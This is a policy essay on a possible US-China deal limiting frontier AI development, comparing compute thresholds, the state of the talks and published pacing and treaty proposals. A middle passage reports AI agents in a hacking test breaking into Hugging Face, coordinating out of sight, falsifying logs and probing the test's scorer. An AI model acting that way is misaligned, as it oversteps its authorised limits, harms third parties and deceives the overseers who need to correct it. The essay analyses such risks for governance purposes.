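# Could a US-China deal on advanced AI leave room for commercial innovation?

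## What would a deal restrict, and what have the two governments agreed so far?

Almost all of the world's most capable AI models come from companies in the United States and China. Both governments treat the technology as a source of economic and military strength, and both have said publicly that its dangers call for some cooperation between them. A deal would restrict the most dangerous AI development in both countries and leave research and industry otherwise free. No such deal exists as of early December 2026, but the two governments have a dialogue, a plan for a channel for reporting incidents to each other, and an oral understanding about AI in military decisions.

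Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work. The Trump administration uses the term much more loosely. Since an executive order of September 2026, American officials have said "super intelligence", or SI, where they used to say artificial intelligence (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). An official who speaks of limits on SI may therefore mean limits on a chatbot or a targeting system. Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. A carve-out exempts an activity from a restriction that would otherwise cover it. For example, a treaty might forbid very large training runs but let hospitals continue medical ones.

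### From chips to products

To make a frontier model, a developer buys or rents tens of thousands of specialised chips in data centres and uses them for a training run, which may last months. During the run, software adjusts a neural network, a mathematical function with many billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network receives a passage of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. The software then changes the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the network can write, translate and program.

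Compute is the amount of arithmetic all this takes. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb for the total in a training run is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Two of the six operations go into the guess and four into working out the correction. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, figures chosen here for easy arithmetic. Its training takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need more than four centuries for that, and ten thousand such chips need about seventeen days.

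The next stage is post-training, which further trains an already trained model. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks or mathematical problems many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, or into an agent, a model that uses tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out long tasks with little supervision.

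Inference is running the trained model to serve users or do work. It takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for the model above. That is a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but if customers use a trillion tokens a day, serving them for thirty days takes as much compute as training did. Products that rely on inference include chat subscriptions, programming assistants, and metered access that a bank builds into its own software.

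Restricting the development of AI is different from restricting its use. A ban on training runs above a certain size would stop companies from building the next model but let them keep selling the current one. A rule that a person must approve every missile launch would bind only armed forces and would not limit training. Companies have a stake in development even when today's products stay legal, because they earn their revenue from inference but raise much of their capital on the promise of the next model. The distinction is less clear in practice, because the same chips can be used for both training and inference. Reinforcement learning also consists largely of running the model, so a data centre doing heavy inference may be serving customers or training a successor.

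### The dangers

Three dangers come up repeatedly in discussions of why either government would want to restrict AI development: misuse by third parties, loss of control, and a race that pushes both countries to be careless.

Misuse is the easiest danger to agree on. Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has suggested that the dialogue borrow the categories of the International AI Safety Report (misuse by non-state actors, malfunction of advanced systems, systemic risks) and start with misuse, especially in cyberattacks and biology. In a separate text, it warns that small groups or even individuals might gain biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories used to have. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the American side of the AI talks, similarly said in May that the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to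 non-state actors, according to Quartz (2026). Neither government gains when a criminal gang acquires a cyberweapon, which is presumably why both could name this danger before agreeing on anything else.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct it. A smaller form has already occurred, but the extreme form is a forecast about systems far beyond today's. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field, according to the US-funded broadcaster VOA.

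In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, when they were supposed to be taking a test of their hacking skills. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI believed it had isolated them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, and VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the attacking agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the program that scored the test worked.

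No person ordered the intrusion, and the agents were running in a developer's own test, so a rule that covered only products on sale would not have applied to them. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were the likely attackers, so for a week the US government could not have learned the cause from the company responsible. The episode is weaker evidence for the extreme forecast, because the agents were pursuing a test score and OpenAI moved to contain them once it knew. But if the target had been a Chinese hospital, officials in Beijing would have had to guess whether it was an accident or an attack. Tsinghua CISS warns that a government could easily mistake such an incident for deliberate escalation when mistrust is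 deep.

The race differs from the other two dangers because it arises between the two countries. Each can tighten its own laws against misuse and order its own companies to test more carefully, but a government that fears the other's lead has a reason to hold back. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), written at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes the concern that governments and companies in an "arms race" will cut corners on safety research and regulation. On the military side, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its adversaries, and that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. Of the three dangers, the race is the strongest reason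 for a deal, since neither government can remove it alone.

### The record of the talks

The first official talks on AI between the two governments took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both sides called them "constructive", China Daily reported, and published little else. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, while the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* interprets this difference as a sign that Beijing saw the dialogue largely as one part of a steadier overall relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington saw it as a specialised channel for managing risk. In August 2024 the American national security adviser,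 Jake Sullivan, met Wang Yi, China's senior foreign-policy official. The Chinese press release pointed to a second round of talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024). The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

That period produced one result, in Lima in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement restricts a use of AI that no company sells. Camp and Bachman call it the most significant advance of the talks to that point. Before the new dialogue began, Asia Society still counted it as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

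The subject returned after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent expected meetings within four to eight weeks, but Quartz reported that by late July the governments had not settled who would attend, where they would meet or what they would discuss. China wanted technical rather than political exchanges. The governments did have some lower-level contact. Domino Theory reported that their science officials met on the sidelines of a G20 gathering in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, where both governments also signed a multilateral text, the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies.

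The written commitments date from Xi's state visit to Washington in late September. Each government issued its own text, and ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese State Council's version has the same two items and the same month, but refers to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". The White House claimed the two sides had agreed to adopt the new name, but the Chinese text doesn't use it. The dialogue and the channel are the firmest commitments so far because both texts include them.

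They also lack detail. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would call for using the channel or what one side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. By mid-November the channel was still not in operation and senior officials were contacting one another directly, according to VOA's *US,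 nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

In prepared remarks on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be the first item on the agenda to concern a company's development work, though it would not oblige anyone to follow the practices. It is unclear whether the exchange that both September texts promised for November took place as a separate meeting.

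Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The best-known result is known only from Bessent, who told the broadcaster CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA noted that no written statement from the meeting contains this agreement. On the day of the meeting, the two presidents and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration on reducing nuclear risks, which Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) describes.

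Bessent also described the understanding in two ways in the same interview. The broader version covers "any military decisions", while the narrower one, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, is that "no major military operation" should start without human involvement. A drone that picks its own targets during an operation ordered by a general would violate the broader version but not the narrower one. The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and to "ensure that AI remains under human control". That could apply well beyond the military, or it could commit China to nothing specific.

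Nothing the two governments have agreed so far limits what a company may train or sell. After the September summit, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought its modest results might already be close to the most the two countries could agree to, because the United States is ahead and China is near enough to believe it can catch up. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that analysts saw no breakthrough but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. These views are compatible, since a channel for reporting accidents can work even if the two rivals never agree to slow down.

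### What each government has said about limits

Trump's statements on AI have been mixed. In mid-September he rejected a slowdown that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had called for, and insisted that AI would do "more good than bad" (Hagstrom, 2026, *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns*). On the day he received Xi in Washington, he posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" (The News International, 2026, *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi*). In late September he said more bluntly that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt US companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

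In Shenzhen he spoke both for and against regulating AI within a day. He told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. In the same speech, according to Interfax-Ukraine, he called AI almost completely good, with some bad elements that need careful handling. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. In remarks quoted in *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), he said he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". At a press conference on 20 November he spoke of "joint guardrails" with China and also said that "whoever wins SI wins".

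Most of this is consistent if Trump objects to rules written by international bodies but accepts a few that he negotiates himself with Xi. The word "globalist" supports that reading, but "anything to control or stifle" would also cover a bilateral limit, and he had turned one down in September. He may have changed his mind in between, or he may have been speaking to different audiences. His remark about trillions of dollars is the most useful for judging a deal because it sets a condition. It would rule out an agreement that stopped the industry's growth, but leave open one with limits narrow enough, or carve-outs wide enough, to keep most of the commercial value. He has not said which rules would meet that condition. Cui Fan, an economist at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington appears to want both joint management of the risks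 and a lasting American lead.

China's public position is steadier and less specific. After the Fox interview, its embassy in Washington said that the two countries should coordinate more closely so that the technology always stays under human control, as Shakil, Martinez and Rozen (2026), in *Trump*, reported for Reuters. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasted Xi's support for coordination with Trump's opposition to constraint. They do differ, but more in tone than in terms. When Guo announced the dialogue in May, he spoke of both promoting the development of AI and improving its governance. In November his colleague Mao Ning, responding to an American-led pact on AI supply chains, called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and objected to exclusive groupings, Tseng reports. That is a demand for access, and it is hard to reconcile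 with American controls on chip exports. Chinese officials do not ask anyone in these statements to train smaller models or build more slowly. "Human control" could mean a ceiling on capability or merely an off switch and a responsible official, and Beijing has not said which it means.

The two presidents have another chance to talk within days, when the G20 summit opens in Miami on 14 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend and that the two will meet there, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). It would be their fourth meeting of the year. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cited officials who said Washington had removed much of the substance from the G20's own agenda and saw the summit mainly as a setting for that meeting.

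## What do published proposals forbid, and what do they leave alone?

The US and Chinese governments have not agreed on any limits for companies, so the detailed proposals come from researchers, think tanks and the AI industry. The strictest would ban training any new model as large as many already available in 2025. The lightest would have the two countries compare safety tests and warn each other about accidents. The pacing proposals of 2026 fall between these and are much vaguer about what companies would have to give up.

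### A ban on larger models

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. More than 50,000 people signed it, according to AI Safety Newsletter. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. The letter does not specify which training runs companies would have to cancel.

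In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, published a draft treaty of fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and as many other countries as possible would join. The researchers argue that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence act reliably in people's interests and that a failure could be permanent. In their view, even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify a halt that might last decades. They concede that no government is ready to sign such a treaty.

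Article I forbids developing or deploying superintelligence. Article II defines it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a far narrower definition than the White House uses. Since no one can predict which training run would produce such a system, the draft also limits the steps that might lead to one. It treats any unauthorised development beyond those limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a company could break the treaty without intending to build it.

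Article IV bans training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs permission and monitoring, while a smaller one needs neither. The article caps post-training at 10²³ FLOP and applies the same cap to any further training of a model that existed before the treaty.

The model in the earlier worked example would take about six times as much training compute as the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling allows. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 16 trillion tokens would fall just under it. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. By their count, developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the ceiling by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling this low because better algorithms will get more capability out of the same compute, and because they consider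 a limit that is too high much more dangerous than one that is too low.

The treaty would set up a technical body to run the system under an executive council. The council's first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. Before starting a run in the observed range, a developer would have to report all its training code and data, then get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the facility. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. A start-up that wanted to train a mid-sized model would therefore need a foreign official's signature, whether it was in California or Hangzhou.

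Many businesses would stay well below these limits. Suppose a law firm further trains a 100-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of its own documents. By the same rule of thumb, that takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a seventeenth of the amount that requires permission. The ceiling on post-training targets large modifications of existing models. Many of those models are open-weight, meaning that their developers have published the parameters for anyone to download, and a treaty cannot undo that release.

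Article V would require anyone who owns a cluster with more capacity than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register such clusters. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists own that many. Under the proposal's optimistic assumptions, sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a secret cluster just below the limit would be a poor way to cheat.

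Owners would keep their chips, and a large data centre could stay where it is under private ownership. A company with a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. Article VI requires the technical body to track every new AI chip from the factory to a declared facility, and it lets the council cap annual production. Article VII requires operators to accept continuous monitoring of their chips' activity and to switch the chips off if inspectors cannot determine what that activity is.

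Article VIII, on research, extends furthest beyond AI companies. It would restrict research on better methods for training general-purpose models, ways to spread training over many unmonitored sites, advances in AI chip manufacturing, and faster or more efficient chip designs. The technical body would decide which of this work may continue under monitoring and which must stop. The ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing the prohibited research. The article would permit and encourage research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks.

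Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea. Their proposal includes such restrictions because, by the estimate they use, the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year, so a limit on training alone would become less effective over time. They also fear that a sudden discovery could allow dangerous models to run on a handful of chips.

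The draft leaves unclear how much commercial research would survive. The article restricts training methods that would move general-purpose models significantly "toward superintelligent performance". The authors' commentary goes further and covers all research that might make AI more capable or cheaper to train, including better algorithms for inference. An engineer who gets better answers from an existing chatbot by changing how it runs would comply with the article but might break the rule as the commentary describes it. The ban on advances in chip fabrication also makes the authors' hope of negligible damage outside AI doubtful because, as they note, manufacturers use some of the same processes for smartphone chips.

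Companies could keep selling their existing models. The treaty sets no ceiling on inference, and the paper lists running existing versions of ChatGPT as a legitimate use of monitored chips. This permission depends on the paper's judgment, made in August 2025, that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. If a model could, the paper says, a treaty would also have to control inference, using more invasive measures.

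That judgment looks less reliable at the end of 2026. Anthropic's Amodei now believes that developers increasingly use AI systems to help build the next ones, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running in a test. Applying the same reasoning to today's models might mean restricting some products that the 2025 text leaves alone.

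The draft lets the head of the technical body authorise training above the ceiling for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities he or she considers safe, but either government can veto an exception. The treaty has no end date. A country may leave after a year's notice, but only if it gives up its large clusters or makes them unusable. Members may use sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military force against a state or company that builds superintelligence anyway. The paper acknowledges that the treaty would hurt industry and financial markets and would give up the American lead.

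### Slowing down without stopping

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing "automated AI development", the use of AI systems to develop better ones. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* counted more than 1,200 signatories and noted that they did not call for a stop or a pause. The signatories fear that automated development could speed up progress until people can no longer understand or control the results, according to the text quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They add that no company or country wants to slow down alone, because its competitors would not.

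The statement therefore asks for a way to slow AI development but leaves open when anyone should use it. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, says that OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the statement. The report also notes that the signatories did not define how pacing would work. That vagueness probably made the statement easier to sign, but it gives companies no way to estimate what pacing would cost them.

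Fortune (2026) suggested that the careful language reflected the regulatory climate. Anthropic had withdrawn its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Washington had already interfered with commercial products more directly than the signatories' requests would.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, although progress "will still seem fast". He cited AI's growing role in its own development and the Hugging Face attack. According to The Indian Express, he warned that within six to twelve months more capable agents could build persistent botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He argued that even an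 extra year or two would give researchers time to greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each frontier company, with much the same access as its employees. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine training as it happens. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He says some of this coordination would need government support for legal reasons, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The last step is coordination with authoritarian governments, which he expects to be considerably harder. He says this step must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he also supports limits on chip exports.

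Amodei expects a deal with China to be the hardest part of his plan, and companies could carry out much of the rest without one. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but he thought research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Customers would then wait longer while development continued at full speed, which is nearly the reverse of what Amodei asked for.

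Amodei's interests are mixed, since his company, Anthropic, is preparing to sell shares to the public and a coordinated slowdown would also bind its competitors. In November he followed the essay with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes principles for AI legislation and lists what Anthropic has done voluntarily. According to blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), Amodei intends Part 2's five main elements as a minimum for any effective law. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks acceptably small.

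This is also where Amodei and the MIRI team disagree most. If careful engineering and testing can make advanced AI safe, a year or two of extra time is valuable, and companies can keep training in the meantime. Scher and colleagues doubt that even five years would be enough. They also reject the hope that AI systems could soon do the safety research themselves, because early systems might be unable to solve the problem or might not be trustworthy. The case for banning a whole field of research, rather than only pacing development, depends largely on these doubts.

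According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment and Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought have laid out how the United States might carry out pacing. The newsletter's own analysis, from December 2026, treats limits on the inputs to AI development as the most representative form of pacing. A government would restrict the compute available to AI companies, or their use of AI to automate research. The newsletter also says that nobody knows exactly what pacing would look like.

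A limit on compute for development could leave companies free to serve their customers, provided that someone can tell whether chips are being used for development or for customers. A limit on automated research would be harder to impose without also restricting ordinary products. AI research is mostly software work, as ChinaTalk notes, so the programming assistant that a company sells to a bank can also help build the next model. The rule would have to let the bank's programmers use the assistant while restricting its use by the developer's own staff.

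ChinaTalk compares these limits with a rule requiring companies to test new models for longer before releasing them. It doesn't count such a delay as pacing, because companies' internal models would keep improving, but it thinks American regulation is heading toward such a rule. The delay could hurt a company that sells access to its models more than a modest limit on compute would, because the company would have paid for a finished model that it could not yet sell.

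The newsletter's broader conclusion is that the United States could probably slow down alone and stay ahead, partly because Chinese developers learn from American models, including by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). If American companies held back new models for an extra six months, their Chinese rivals would have nothing newer to copy during that time. This weakens the case for waiting until China signs a deal before slowing down, though the United States would still have no say over what Chinese companies develop.

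The Center for American Progress report, written before the September talks, recommended five things American officials could ask China for immediately, none of which would limit training or sales. They were an "AI red phone" for urgent warnings, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group on pacing with a date for its next meeting, a declaration in favour of publishing research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and control, and a joint statement by the two presidents. The think tank started with these because, it argued, safety research needs time more than money or chips, and the two governments could begin to create that time even without trusting each other.

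The definition of a security threat is the report's most important item for industry. Chinese state television had called for distinguishing genuine security threats from technological competition, and the report recommends adopting that distinction and defining threats narrowly. Anything outside the definition would remain ordinary competition, while the two countries might later agree to slow down work that falls within it. The report also limits research sharing to alignment and control, so companies could keep private the methods that improve their products. The two governments have since announced an incident channel and another round of talks, which match parts of the report's list, but they have not announced a shared definition.

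### Exchanging tests and warnings

Some proposals do not aim to slow development. Before the September talks, American officials floated asking AI companies in both countries to police themselves and share information to prevent AI-driven cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report that the Center for American Progress quotes. The think tank considers self-policing inadequate after the summer's incidents. Self-policing would cost companies little, but a government would learn only what the other side's companies chose to share.

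In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (July 2026), Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, proposed that a neutral technical body set standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorised auditors would test models against these standards before release and certify those that pass. The United States could bar cloud providers and platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face from hosting foreign open-weight models that lack a certificate. China could set up a similar system or rely on the American one. As a first step, the two governments would exchange information about risks and ways of testing for them.

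MacCarthy's main reason is commercial. Both countries are moving towards banning each other's models, which he thinks would be expensive because many American companies already depend on Chinese ones. Airbnb reportedly uses Alibaba's Qwen for a customer-service application, and the delivery company DoorDash and the legal-services firm Harvey also use Chinese models. MacCarthy cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. A common test would let these companies keep using Chinese models.

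His tests could keep a dangerous model off the market, but they would come too late to do much about accidents during development, such as the Hugging Face attack.

Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual route to their treaty, which they present as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. Its early stages are about as light. The two countries would promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. Later they would open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, and announce large training runs in advance. The reports would exclude the models' parameters and algorithms, but announcing a large training run would still give the other government commercially valuable information, because it would reveal that a new model is on its way. The incident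 channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September would fit into this part of the scenario, well before any limit on training.

### Which proposals plan for business

The table runs roughly from the strictest limits on development to the lightest. The two ChinaTalk rows describe general forms of regulation, not any one author's plan.

| Proposal | Training | Research | Deployment | Existing products |
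|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, as in AI Safety Newsletter | Ban on developing superintelligence, without a FLOP limit | No separate rule | No separate rule | No rule |
| MIRI draft treaty, Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for post-training; approval and monitoring above 10²² | Ban or monitoring for general-purpose training methods, dispersed training and better AI chips; freedom for specific applications | Ban on superintelligence; monitoring of large chip clusters | Free to run on monitored chips; further training only up to 10²³ FLOP |
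| Limits on inputs, ChinaTalk | Less compute for developers | Limits on automated AI research | No direct limit | No direct limit |
| Three-step plan, Amodei | Training continues, with outside evaluators and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | More time for safety research | Outside checks on safety practices | No withdrawal |
| "Pacing the Frontier", as in The Decoder | No limit yet; development of tools for pacing | Automated AI research as the main target of those tools | No rule | No rule |
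| Five steps for the talks, Center for American Progress | No limit yet; a working group on pacing | Publication of alignment and control research | No rule | No rule |
| Longer delays before release, ChinaTalk | No limit | No limit | More testing time before release | No direct limit |
| Common tests, MacCarthy | No limit | Exchange of testing methods | Certificate before release | Continued access to the other country's certified models |

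The MIRI draft has the most detailed plan for commercial use, though it would also do the most damage to the industry. It specifies who keeps the chips, which models may keep running, how a small company would access its hardware and what kinds of applied research could continue. It needs these rules because a treaty that monitors nearly every large cluster would otherwise shut down ordinary services by accident. MacCarthy also designs for commerce, but his aim is to protect the freedom to buy and sell models across the border.

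The pacing proposals mostly assume that commercial use will survive. Amodei says training and technical progress will continue, only more slowly. The employees' statement leaves the question to whoever builds the tools, and the Center for American Progress leaves it to negotiators who have yet to define a threat. The assumption is reasonable if the limits are mild, but less so if a government restricts compute or automated research, because it would then have to decide which chips are being used for development and which uses of a programming assistant count as research.

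A proposal can provide for existing products without leaving room for innovation. Under the MIRI draft, a company could keep earning money from its current models and build new applications on them, but it could not train a much larger general-purpose successor. Investors who funded the company for that successor would lose much of what they paid for. That loss alone would probably violate Trump's condition that rules must not destroy "trillions of dollars of value." Mild pacing might meet his condition, but nobody can be confident of that until a proposal states how much companies would have to slow down.

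## Where could the line between dangerous development and ordinary business be drawn?

A deal that stops only some AI work needs a trigger, meaning a fact about a company's work that brings the rules into force. Negotiators could use the compute in a training run, the measured abilities of the finished model, the kind of work a company does, or how customers use the product. They would want a trigger that catches dangerous work but not harmless work, and companies would want one they can check before spending any money. Training compute is the easiest of the four to check in advance, and lawmakers in Europe and California have already adopted it.

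### Training compute

A developer chooses the number of parameters and the amount of training data before a run starts, so it can estimate the compute at that point. By the earlier rule of thumb, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 7 × 10²³ FLOP.

Training a 70-billion-parameter model on the same data takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Whether these models would be legal depends on whose threshold applies. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set numerical ceilings on training. These ceilings vary a thousandfold, from 10²⁴ FLOP in the MIRI draft to 10²⁷. The thresholds in existing law fall within that range, but a company that crosses one may continue training, though it takes on extra duties.

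| Threshold | What happens above it | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP, MIRI draft | Ban | Below | Above |
| 10²⁵ FLOP, EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk, with extra duties | Below | Below |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, California's SB 53 | Published safety framework and incident reports | Below | Below |
| 10²⁷ FLOP, the two loosest proposals | Ban | Below | Below |

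Published estimates for some well-known models are similar. Scher and colleagues give a figure of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, which is less than the 70-billion-parameter example but four times their ceiling. They note that confident estimates exist for only some models because developers publish so little.

Training compute is a rough guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute, according to Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. A compute limit set between the two models would have banned Grok 4 but allowed GPT-5.

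A limit based only on compute would also cover large models with narrow purposes, such as one that only predicts the weather. California's law avoids this by covering a model only if its developer trained it on broad data, designed it for general output, and made it adaptable to many different tasks, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law's heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A revenue test spares start-ups, but it would make little sense in a treaty about dangerous models, since a small company's model can be just as dangerous as a large one's.

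An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which never became law, would have covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train at average cloud prices, according to a California State Assembly analysis. As chip prices fell, more models above the compute threshold would have cost less than $100 million to train, and the law would not have covered them. From 2027 a regulator would have set the compute threshold, so a company planning a training run two years ahead could not have known what it would be.

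Two of the four proposals that set numerical limits also cap processing speed, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations per second. At the lower speed, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take more than three years, so the speed cap would constrain a developer long before the cap on total training compute did. Chips run at the same speed whether they are training a model or serving customers, so negotiators would have to specify whether the speed cap also applies to inference.

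### How a fixed threshold ages

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, which the field calls algorithmic progress. If methods improve g-fold a year, a training run at a fixed ceiling C will achieve after t years what C × gᵗ would achieve today. Over three years, the factor gᵗ is 27 if methods improve three-fold a year and 216 if they improve six-fold. A model trained at the MIRI ceiling three years from now would therefore match one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today at the slower rate, which is above the European threshold, or 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the faster rate, which is above California's.

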